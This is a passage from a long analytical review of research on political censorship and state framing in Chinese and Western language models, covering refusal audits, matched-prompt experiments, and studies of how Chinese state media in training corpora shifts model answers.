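Powdthavee thinks the reversal fits moderation of particular subjects in DeepSeek's Mandarin training. A simpler possible explanation is that DeepSeek tends to give similar ratings to everything in Mandarin, which would make it look strict about institutional acts and lenient about private ones without any political training. Its Mandarin averages for the two kinds of scenario were only 0.24 points apart, compared with 1.05 for the Western models. The reversal had nearly disappeared in the second study, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but that study used different scenarios and possibly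 different model versions.

The statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the second study, DeepSeek's 600 Mandarin ratings of institutional acts came from 30 scenarios, each rated 20 times. Repeated ratings of one scenario are not independent evidence about how the model treats a whole subject. The analysis also left out refusals, although DeepSeek and GPT-4o both refused some of the Mandarin institutional scenarios. Strictness about bribery or tax evasion is also not clearly censorship, because a model could learn it from ordinary legal and official writing in Chinese.

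### Market demand and culture

Chinese developers might restrict political answers because their customers want them to. A patriotic user may complain if a chatbot calls Taiwan a country, and a company could adopt the official wording to avoid such complaints even if no regulator required it. The 30 less sensitive questions can't test for this kind of customer pressure, because public feeling is strong on some of the same subjects that the state restricts. They only weaken the idea that Chinese customers prefer cautious assistants in general.

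Commercial motives explain some of the behaviour better than the rest. A user who asks who the activist Xu Zhiyong is presumably wants to know, so a company gains little from refusing to answer unless it fears the authorities. Pan and Xu also report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao may have been the cause. Such a refusal seems unlikely to please a customer, but it could be a side effect of political restrictions.

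Research on values gives another reason to doubt a broad cultural explanation. Powdthavee cites work by Haslett and colleagues, who found that leading models, including Chinese ones, express values closer to those of Western populations than to those of Chinese people, even in Mandarin. If Chinese developers were successfully adapting their models to Chinese tastes in general, the models' values should be closer to those of Chinese people. Culture could still influence answers on particular subjects, such as Taiwan.

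To test market demand properly, researchers would need models whose developers face the same legal requirements but serve different customers. They can approximate this by telling one model that it has different customers. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, did this for the evaluation company Vals AI by telling models they were working inside a company in a given country. Naming the United States generally made the answers less favourable to China. Some models can therefore adapt to their apparent audience, and prompt language may have a similar effect because it suggests where the user lives. The experiment doesn't show whether developers trained models to adapt, or whether any such training was for commercial or political reasons. A model can also learn from its corpus that people in different countries expect different answers.

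### How Chinese developers differ in late 2026

Ozerov's audit, published on October 12, 2026, covers much newer models than Pan and Xu's study. It put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to more than two dozen models from China, the United States and other countries. Each answer received a score between −1 and +1 for what Ozerov calls "pro-China lean", which includes agreeing with official positions, describing the government favourably and siding with its authority. Most models gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for the Chinese models than for the American ones.

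The Chinese models differed from one another. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. The main chart appears to list the models from most to least pro-China, starting with DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro is listed below several non-Chinese models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The most recent DeepSeek model refused many political questions, while other recent Chinese models seldom refused and often endorsed official positions.

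These differences make the scoring of refusals important. The audit's chart lets readers count a refusal as 0 or +1, or leave it out. Counting refusals as 0 gives a model that declines to discuss a massacre the same score as one that gives a mixed answer, while counting them as +1 gives it the same score as one that defends the government. DeepSeek's place relative to a model that rarely refuses could depend on this choice. A pro-China score also doesn't measure censorship, because a favourable statement about the Chinese government can be true and can result from censorship training, data or culture.

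Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published another large audit on September 28. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, describes how the company asked models 967 hand-picked questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. An automated grader classified each answer as balanced, repeating the party's position, evasive or a refusal. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. Two Western models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small, gave balanced answers to 70% and 92%, respectively.

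The Chinese models gave mostly balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China, so low skill or a general inability to discuss difficult subjects is a less likely cause, although the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. Some political slant did appear outside Chinese subjects. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description but ended by defending China's approach to the internet. Jarvis AI notes that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and has a commercial interest in showing problems with Chinese competitors. Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers, so outsiders can check its judgments.

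DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions. On another set of political prompts, described in *Model Audit*, it refused 22.5%, slightly less than the 23.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many refusals on that set concerned leaders of countries other than China. Refusal rates therefore depend heavily on the questions, and a low rate doesn't rule out political training. In a test with images, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that the newest Chinese model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, refused 0.1% of prompts, less than any of the non-Chinese models.

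Chinese developers work under the same national rules and can draw on the same Chinese web, so neither alone explains why their models differ so much. Developers may interpret the rules differently, choose different data or rely to different degrees on filters outside the model. *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found unexpected differences between models and suggests that Chinese labs may therefore have some freedom over how much they censor. Because the models vary, an average for "Chinese models" depends on which ones a study includes. In Pan and Xu's data, the average refusal rate for the four Chinese models is about 35%, but it would be 26% without BaiChuan and 43% without ChatGLM.

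### What would count as a fair match

Developer skill is not a good explanation for DeepSeek's political errors in Pan and Xu's study, though it could explain such errors in a study that compared a weak Chinese model with a strong Western one. DeepSeek was the newest and probably most capable of the four Chinese models, yet it had the highest rate of complete inaccuracy, about 22%. The rate was 6% for GPT-3.5, a weaker model from 2023, and about 8% for GPT-4o, which was tested in the same year as DeepSeek and refused almost nothing. If skill were the main cause, DeepSeek should have been much closer to GPT-4o than the Chinese models of 2023 were.

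Researchers comparing the latest models need a new pairing, and GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's smaller model, looks like a better match for DeepSeek V4 Pro than GPT-5.5 does. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimates that DeepSeek V4 is about eight months behind the leading American models. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, GPT-5.4 mini 73% and GPT-5.5 81%. On PortBench, another software test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, GPT-5.4 mini 41% and GPT-5.5 78%.

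Coding scores are a poor guide to knowledge of Chinese politics, however. A small model can be good at programming and still know fewer obscure facts than a large one. If GPT-5.4 mini had never learned about a village protest, its failure to describe the event would make DeepSeek look less restricted than it was. Researchers would do better to match models on nonpolitical Chinese facts that are as obscure as the sensitive ones, such as a county's floods, a factory opening or the career of a minor athlete. They could judge obscurity by counting the pages that mention each subject in an uncensored collection of text. The matching questions should exclude sensitive politics, because matching models on those questions would remove part of the difference under study.

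The models should also respond similarly when they lack the information to answer a question. One may make up a biography for an obscure person, while another responds that it has no information. In a study of political questions, the first response would look inaccurate and the second might look like a refusal. Researchers could detect this difference by asking about invented people and events, and then account for it.

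Even two models with equal knowledge may not be a suitable pair, because Western models also vary. In Aleph Alpha's audit, the best Chinese model was 29 percentage points behind Claude Sonnet 5 and 51 points behind Mistral Small. Mistral Medium, a larger model, would give a different result again. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, reports that it denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 Chinese-language answers, but in none of its French or English ones. The LessWrong post that measured Chinese bias used Mistral as its unbiased standard, which is risky if the chosen model has the same problem.

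A Western model may have learned from a Chinese one. According to Jarvis AI, Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2. Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 training examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million (less than 0.04%), but this explanation is untested. If it is right, a comparison with Nemotron would understate the effect of Chinese political training, because both models would show some of that effect. Researchers can reduce this risk by using Western models from several developers and reporting the gap for each model separately.

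## Matched prompts that tell political restriction from general caution

A chat model with no political training may still refuse a question about China because of general safety tuning. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *R1dacted* when they looked for prompts to test DeepSeek-R1. The only relevant public collection they found had 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. R1 gave censored answers to many of them, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83%. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China, so researchers who counted R1's refusals on them could have mistaken ordinary caution for censorship.

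Researchers can remove such prompts or use matched prompts, which differ in only one feature, such as the country named. A model that is merely cautious should refuse both versions equally often. Matched prompts also reduce the need for an equally capable Western model, because researchers can compare a model with itself.

### Removing prompts that other models refuse

Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global censorship", where all leading models refuse, from "local censorship", where only the model under study does. To find examples of local censorship, they compiled 96 sensitive topics using 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They then put the questions to o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and discarded those that any of the three treated as unsafe. They kept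 only the remaining questions that R1 censored, about 10,030 in total.

R1 refused only 2.7% of these questions. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock reply favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. General safety tuning poorly explains such replies, because it teaches a model to decline or add warnings, not to recite a government's territorial claims.

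The collection can't show how often R1 censors its answers, because in the last selection step the researchers removed every question R1 answered properly, which fixed its rate at 100%. The selection also distorts comparisons with other models. DeepSeek-V3 gave censored answers to 13.4% of the questions, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030, but even a model that censored just as much as R1, on somewhat different questions, would have looked less restricted on this set. For the same reason, R1's rate of 99.6% on Chinese translations of the questions is not evidence that it censors less in Chinese than in English.

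For a fairer estimate, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics, and its lowest rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward. R1 censors most questions on these topics even without the selection. However, the new questions covered only sensitive Chinese topics, so they can't show how R1 would treat similar questions about another country.

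Screening with three American models can show that a question is not widely considered harmful, but R1 could still be more cautious than all three. The type of task matters too, since R1 summarized and translated the deleted articles without any sign of censorship. A good test should therefore keep the task the same and change only the country.

### Changing the country in harmful prompts

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried this with what appears to be the same public collection. They had a language model rewrite the Chinese prompts for other countries, including the United States, France and Russia. They combined 1,800 of these with 1,800 prompts based on censored tweets and tested seven models. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B refused 38.7% of the full set and GPT-4o refused 37.4%, while Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B refused the most, at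 63.1%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that refusals do not differ across countries, although the models refused prompts about China and Russia the most.

This is weak evidence against political training in Chinese models. A model may refuse a harmful request whatever the country, which leaves little room for a difference. Rewriting the prompts could also change more than the country. Only two of the seven models had any connection to a Chinese developer, and one of those was a Llama model distilled from R1. Naseh and colleagues found that this distilled model had kept almost none of R1's censorship.

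Yadav and colleagues also made a neutral version of each prompt, which asked only whether the model could answer questions about the prompt's topics. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 38.7% to 4.8%, and GPT-4o's from 37.4% to 7.0%. Most refusals therefore depended on what the original prompt asked for, not on its topic alone. However, the neutral version is very easy to pass, because a model can agree to discuss a topic and then refuse an actual question about it.

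### Comparing political and nonpolitical harm

Menglin Liu and colleagues report two more careful tests in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). They also tested two small models with published weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but left them out of the main comparison between countries.

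In one test, researchers matched 58 requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election or staging a coup, with 58 nonpolitical harmful requests of similar severity.

| Average refusal rate | Authoritarian acts | Nonpolitical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 88.8% | 100% |
| Four American models | 64.7% | 94.3% |

The difference-in-differences is (88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3) = 18.4 percentage points, which suggests that the Chinese models are especially restrictive about politics. But chance could easily produce this result with only eight models. Of the 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four, 17 give a difference at least as large, for a p-value of 0.243.

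The result also depends heavily on Gemini, which refused only 20.7% of the political requests, while the other American models refused between 60% and 90%. Without Gemini and GPT-4o, the difference is −0.9 points. The requests are a poor test of Chinese censorship, because ordinary safety policies would lead a model to refuse to help plan a coup in any country.

### Changing only the place

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used peaceful, lawful requests from an ordinary citizen. They chose 18 policy topics, such as the minimum wage and voter identification, and wrote 12 versions of a request for each, making 216 in all. The versions vary three features:

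- The place is in China, in a foreign democracy or invented.
- The user wants to organize other people or only to write an opinion.
- The user supports or opposes the government's policy.

For example, one prompt is a request for help organizing a sit-in in Chongqing and Changsha to support the Chinese government's rules on campus speech. In matching prompts, the sit-in is in Boston and Denver or in the invented towns of Mapleton and Springdale. Only the names of the cities and the government change.

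The table shows how often the models refused the English versions.

| Model | China | Foreign democracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 |
| Average of the Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 62 |
| Average of the American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 23 |

Uniform caution can't explain these gaps, because each model received the same requests about every place. The Chinese models refused 28.5% of the requests about invented places, close to their rate for foreign democracies, so they were not simply reacting to unfamiliar places. AI reviewers classified the responses, but human coders who checked a sample of 480 found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign democracies.

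Doubao refused the most requests about China of the four models, but it also refused most requests about foreign democracies, so much of its behaviour may be general caution. The gap between its two refusal rates is the smallest of the four, though it could hardly have been much larger because Doubao already refused nearly every request about China.

Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the refusals came from the models' training or from the hosting services' filters, because they accessed the models through those services and counted content blocks, such as Alibaba's, as refusals.

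### Organizing people and expressing an opinion

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts that could help people act together. Liu and colleagues tested whether the Chinese models' refusals follow the same pattern. These are the average rates across all three kinds of place:

| Request | Supports the policy | Opposes the policy |
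|---|---|---|
| Write an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organize people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help with organizing raised the refusal rate by 27 points on average, and asking for help opposing the policy raised it by 15. The models refused to help organize support for a policy more often than they refused to help write against one, whereas a model trained only to suppress opposition should refuse the writing request more often.

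A general reluctance to help gather crowds might produce the same pattern, so Liu and colleagues added 12 nonpolitical requests, such as one about a charity book drive. Organizing raised refusals of these by only 8 percentage points, or two extra refusals in 24 responses, which means its effect was about 19 points larger for political requests. The p-value for this difference is 0.037 if the calculation allows for variation between topics, but 0.26 if it allows for variation between the four models. The evidence is therefore weak for Chinese models in general.

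The models also differed widely. Organizing raised the refusal rate by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but lowered it by 2 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek refused almost all requests about China, whether or not they involved organizing.

Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models only to classify whether each request involved organizing people. Three of the models correctly classified 95.2% of the political opinion requests as not involving organizing, so they could recognize a distinction that often made no difference to whether they refused. Doubao refused to classify requests about political organizing in China in 61 of 72 attempts, but never refused when the place was foreign or invented, or when the activity was nonpolitical. Classifying a request does not help anyone hold a protest, so concern about the consequences of helping is unlikely to explain these refusals.

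### Other reasons to treat China differently

The American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment also treated China differently, refusing 22.9% of requests about China and none about foreign democracies. The published percentages imply that 66 of their 67 refusals concerned China and that 65 involved organizing. The models refused about two-thirds of the requests to organize opposition in China.

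These models have presumably had no training to satisfy Chinese censors. A more likely explanation is that a model tuned to avoid harm may hesitate to help organize protests in China because organizers there risk arrest. If this concern added the same 23 points to the Chinese models' refusals, it would leave 39 of their 62 points unexplained. The concern's actual contribution could be larger or smaller, because the experiment doesn't show that it affects both groups equally.

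Concern for the user does not explain all of the Chinese models' refusals. DeepSeek refused 65 of the 72 requests about China and answered only seven. Eighteen of the 72 asked for help writing in support of a Chinese government policy, so DeepSeek refused at least 11 of those, even though a citizen takes little risk by publishing, for example, an essay in favour of the government's pension plan.

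Another study suggests that the difference may not be specific to China. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write material critical of governments and leaders. It found that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the government was repressive. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as the developers. Western models can therefore refuse more often for some countries than for others, whether or not their developers intended this.

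All the real foreign places in Liu and colleagues' experiment were in democracies, so it can't distinguish special treatment of China from special treatment of countries where protest is dangerous. Adding versions set in Iran or Vietnam would help, because a model with specifically Chinese political training should refuse more requests about China than about those countries.

The gap could also come from the training corpus. Chinese text about strikes and petitions in China may contain many official warnings and reports of arrests, while text about strikes in France may treat them as ordinary news. A model could learn from this difference to be more careful about China, even if its developer's safety training never mentioned China. Changing the city in a prompt also changes everything the model has learned to associate with that city. Liu and colleagues therefore make no claim about which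 stage of development produced the gap.

### Subject matter and strength of wording

General safety tuning should make a model more likely to refuse as a prompt becomes more hostile, while political restriction should depend mainly on the subject. Greg Frank tested this idea in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*. Frank wrote prompts on eight sensitive Chinese subjects at four strengths, from neutral to provocative, and paired each with a prompt about a similar foreign case. For example, Frank paired prompts about Tiananmen with prompts about Kent State University, where American soldiers shot and killed four students in 1970, and prompts about Xinjiang with prompts about the wartime internment of Japanese Americans.

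Frank reports that Chinese models refused even neutral questions about what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only strongly worded prompts, such as one that called Xi Jinping a dictator. Refusing a neutral historical question suggests that the subject triggered the refusal. The contrast with Phi-4 is less convincing, because Phi-4 refused none of the English prompts and only a few of the Chinese ones, and the Chinese set included only the two harshest levels of wording, with no neutral questions.

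Frank also compared how 46 models from 28 developers handled Chinese subjects and their foreign parallels. Many models showed large differences in an initial test with eight prompts of each kind, but most of these differences disappeared with 32. A positive number in this table means that a model restricted Chinese subjects more than the parallels.

| Model | Gap with 8 prompts | Gap with 32 prompts |
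|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu's Ernie | −50 points | +74 points |

Frank attributes the early results to noise, and with eight prompts, a single changed answer moves a rate by 12.5 points. But chance alone is unlikely to explain changes this large. If Kimi K2's true gap were about 9 points, eight randomly chosen pairs would almost never produce a gap of 88. The first eight prompts may have been unusual, or the models may have behaved differently the second time. Frank reached them through OpenRouter, so the host or a filter may have changed.

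Of the 38 models with usable results in the larger test, 29 had gaps within 10 points, including all the leading Western models. Ernie and Qwen3-8B had the largest gaps, both 74 points. Amazon's Nova had a gap of 38 points, larger than most Chinese models in the test. Frank suggests that Nova's training data may be responsible, which would make Nova an example of a China-specific gap without Chinese censorship training.

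### When refusals fall and state framing rises

A gap in refusals leaves out state framing and other evasive answers, whose share can change with the language of the prompt.

When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign democracies fell from 62 points to about 18. But about 23% of the Chinese models' political responses in Chinese only partly helped or steered the user towards official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting these responses as failures to help raises the Chinese-language gap to 32 points.

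Some of the remaining difference between languages could come from translation. *CSSBench* (2026), a safety test for Chinese-language models, gives the example of "kill a child process", a harmless programming instruction that can seem more or less dangerous once translated. It also notes that prompts translated from English miss many of the indirect political expressions that Chinese users have developed under censorship. Matched prompts are therefore more reliable within one language than across two.

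Frank's results for Alibaba's Qwen models show that refusals alone can be a misleading measure. Frank gave each model 16 Chinese-language prompts on sensitive subjects and had Google's Gemini score the answers from 1, for neutral information, to 5, for pure government talking points.

| Model | Release | Refused | Average state-framing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
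| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on the foreign parallels. The Qwen3.5 models gave the government's account in every answer that Gemini scored, so a study that counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that Alibaba had removed its restrictions between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

The evidence for a trend is weak, since a rate of 25% here means four refusals. Two of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were also short scripts that Gemini labeled as similar to refusals. Gemini may overestimate state framing as well. In a related task, it classified 43 answers as politically evasive, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14. Human reviewers did confirm the high level of state framing in Qwen2.5-7B, the oldest of these models, finding propaganda in 94% of the Chinese-language answers they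 checked.

Guang Yang and colleagues report a similar change in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, a much larger test of models that describe images. They compared four generations of Qwen, with 2,412 trials each. State framing rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%, while refusals went from 9.0% to 5.4%, 2.0% and 4.6%. The typical answer also became about four times as long, so the models would have seemed to be becoming more open if judged by response length, which Pan and Xu used as a sign of censorship. A search for typical refusal phrases found only 4.6% of the answers that used state framing.

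Yang and colleagues also compared sensitive images, such as the photograph of a man blocking tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, with politically acceptable ones, such as the official portrait of Mao.

| Answers with state framing | Sensitive images | Acceptable images |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 18.4% | 3.5% |
| Non-Chinese models | 5.9% | 0.4% |

The gap in state framing between Chinese and non-Chinese models was 9.3 points larger for sensitive images than for acceptable ones. When GPT-5.5 judged the same answers instead of Claude Opus 4.7, that difference fell to 4.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The result also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Chinese models used state framing about three times as often as non-Chinese models on sensitive images, but more than nine times as often on acceptable ones. The ratio for acceptable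 images is very uncertain because it depends on only two answers from non-Chinese models.

Yang and colleagues argue that the training data is unlikely to explain the gap, because the gap is concentrated on sensitive subjects. However, the training data could also cause such a pattern, as it could with Pan and Xu's questions.

Pretraining text is also a more plausible cause of state framing than of refusals. The Chinese state has much less reason to control what people write about Kent State than about Tiananmen, so pretraining text alone could lead a model to give the official account of Tiananmen and a factual account of Kent State.

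## What Chinese-language data does to models made elsewhere

American and European developers gather text from the same internet as Chinese ones, so their models also learn from Chinese state media, official websites and censored platforms. Chinese rules don't require these developers to train their models to avoid political subjects. If a Western model still describes the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, its training text is a more likely cause than censorship training. Researchers can therefore use Western models to get some idea of the effect of training text alone. The exception is when a Western developer has trained a model on a Chinese model's answers, as Nvidia did with Nemotron.

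Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did the most extensive research on this effect, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*. In six linked studies, they looked for Chinese state text in an open training corpus, tested whether commercial models had memorized such text, trained a model on more of it, and compared commercial models' answers in different languages.

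### State text in training corpora

Waight and colleagues call two collections of Chinese articles "state-coordinated media." One contains about 530,000 newspaper articles, published between 2012 and 2022, that an earlier study traced to central government scripts. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

They compared both collections with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program measured how many five-word sequences each of the 189 million Chinese documents shared with the state articles, and counted a match when the overlap passed a threshold. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other judged that this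 was true of 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Documents about football or the weather matched at around this rate, but documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions matched at rates from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding state outlets would not remove most of this material.

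Waight and colleagues found that the matches outnumber documents containing text copied from Chinese Wikipedia by 12 to one. They also give a ratio of about 41 to one, but this exaggerates the difference because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. Most matching documents share only some passages with a state article, so the proportion of state-written text is lower than 1.64%. However, the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state publishes, and match rates were higher for articles from Xinhua and transcripts of the main state television news.

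Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state text in the models' output. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted how often it reproduced the rest almost exactly. Three GPT models and two Claude models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases.

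The models had probably seen the state's stock political phrases in training rather than guessed how they ended, because these phrases were harder to guess than ordinary ones. In CulturaX, about 6% of the openings of state phrases had only one recorded continuation, compared with 44% of those of ordinary phrases. However, memorizing a phrase need not affect how a model answers a political question.

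### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

To test whether state text does change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. They chose it partly because its original corpus contained very little Chinese and probably almost no Chinese state media. They trained three copies, each on a different set of Chinese documents:

- Scripted news consisted of newspaper articles that the earlier study had identified as written by the government.
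- Other controlled news came from the same pool of newspapers, which the state controls, but the government had not scripted these articles. The researchers matched them to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length.
- Web text came from CulturaX and had little or no wording in common with state-coordinated media. The researchers matched it to the scripted articles only by length.

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They then post-trained every saved version on the same 6,706 general instructions and answers, nearly all in English. They did the same with the original Llama 2, which served as the baseline. Because all the versions received the same post-training, it can't by itself explain the differences between them.

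The researchers then asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader. GPT-4o compared each answer with the baseline's and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o should choose the new version's answer about 50% of the time.

After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so this result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

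The other two sets of documents help to show which feature of the scripted news mattered:

| Models compared | What is the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and baseline | Original model and post-training | Extra training on Chinese text |
| Other controlled news and web text | Also the language and amount of extra training | News style, subjects, dates and degree of state control |
| Scripted news and other controlled news | Also the news style, broad topic and year | Whether the government scripted the article |

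All three sets, including the ordinary web text, made the model more favourable to China than the baseline, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the strongest effect, although the paper shows the gaps between the three models only in a chart, without figures. Government scripting is the most likely reason for the stronger effect. The other controlled news was also in Chinese, in a news style and on similar topics, so neither language nor style can easily explain the difference.

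The match was imperfect because the topic categories were as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so a scripted article might praise a national leader while its match reported on a county budget. The web text also isn't a neutral comparison, because Chinese censors had already removed some criticism from it.

Individual answers did not always follow the overall pattern. After 64,000 examples, the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy. The baseline and the web-text model answered yes, the model trained on other controlled news called the system a hybrid, and the model trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country". But when the researchers asked whether China's local elections are fair, the web-text model answered yes and wrongly described a multi-party system. The model trained on other controlled news gave a more critical answer than the baseline and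 mentioned "many unfair regulations".

The figure of almost 80% is how often the answers were more favourable, whether they were slightly warmer or completely reversed. As a check, Waight and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer separately instead of comparing it with the baseline, and scripted news again had the largest effect. They also got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a setting that put tighter limits on how training could change the model.

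The effect of scripted news was strongest when the questions were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. It was also clear in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese, but smaller in languages such as Russian and Spanish. English answers also changed, though less than Chinese ones, so comparing answers in the two languages, as Pan and Xu do, captures only part of the corpus's effect.

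### From the experiment to a commercial model

The Llama experiment is good evidence that text can lead a model to use state framing without censorship training. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial model.

The scripted-news set had a far higher concentration of state text than ordinary training data. All of its documents were state text, compared with 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a difference of about 60 times. The gap is smaller for the subjects the questions covered, because up to 24% of the CulturaX documents on some political keywords matched state text.

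The model also saw the state text at the end of its pretraining, and later examples tend to affect a model more than earlier ones. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an account of the research for general readers, the researchers give this as a reason to be cautious about the result. In a commercial model, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of words of other text.

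Post-training may also weaken the effect. When Waight and colleagues translated the instructions and answers into Chinese, the models' answers moved less from the baseline. Chinese developers presumably do much of their post-training in Chinese, and commercial developers everywhere use far more than 6,706 examples. Post-training could therefore remove some of the slant a model picked up from its corpus, even unintentionally.

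The experiment also tested only the effect of adding state text. Censorship removes text too, and continued pretraining can't reproduce that because Llama 2 had already learned from uncensored English pages. A model never trained on an independent account of June 1989 might respond differently to the same state articles. The experiment could therefore underestimate the corpus effect in this respect, even though the high concentration of state text probably exaggerates it.

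### Asking commercial models in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state text, they should also be more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and registered their plan before collecting the judgments. They asked the model the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which one came from the Chinese prompt.

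For questions about China, the research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese. The 52.8% is an average, though, and the assistants strongly favoured the Chinese version on some of these questions and the English version on others.

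The researchers extended the test to more models, using AI models as judges, and found the same pattern in all of them. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The effect was stronger in each company's larger model, so it does not seem to be limited to small models like the ones in the Llama experiment. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but the results for the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

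Researchers' questions can differ from what people normally ask, so Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with 822 Chinese prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a sample of real prompts about Chinese politics, nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so some of this slant may end up in text that users present as their own.

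The language gap has possible causes besides state media. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even where no one censors them. A model may also adapt its answer when the language of the prompt suggests that the user is Chinese. The Llama experiment makes state media a more plausible cause, but it can't show how much state media contributes to the gap in GPT-4o or Claude.

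### The same pattern in 37 countries

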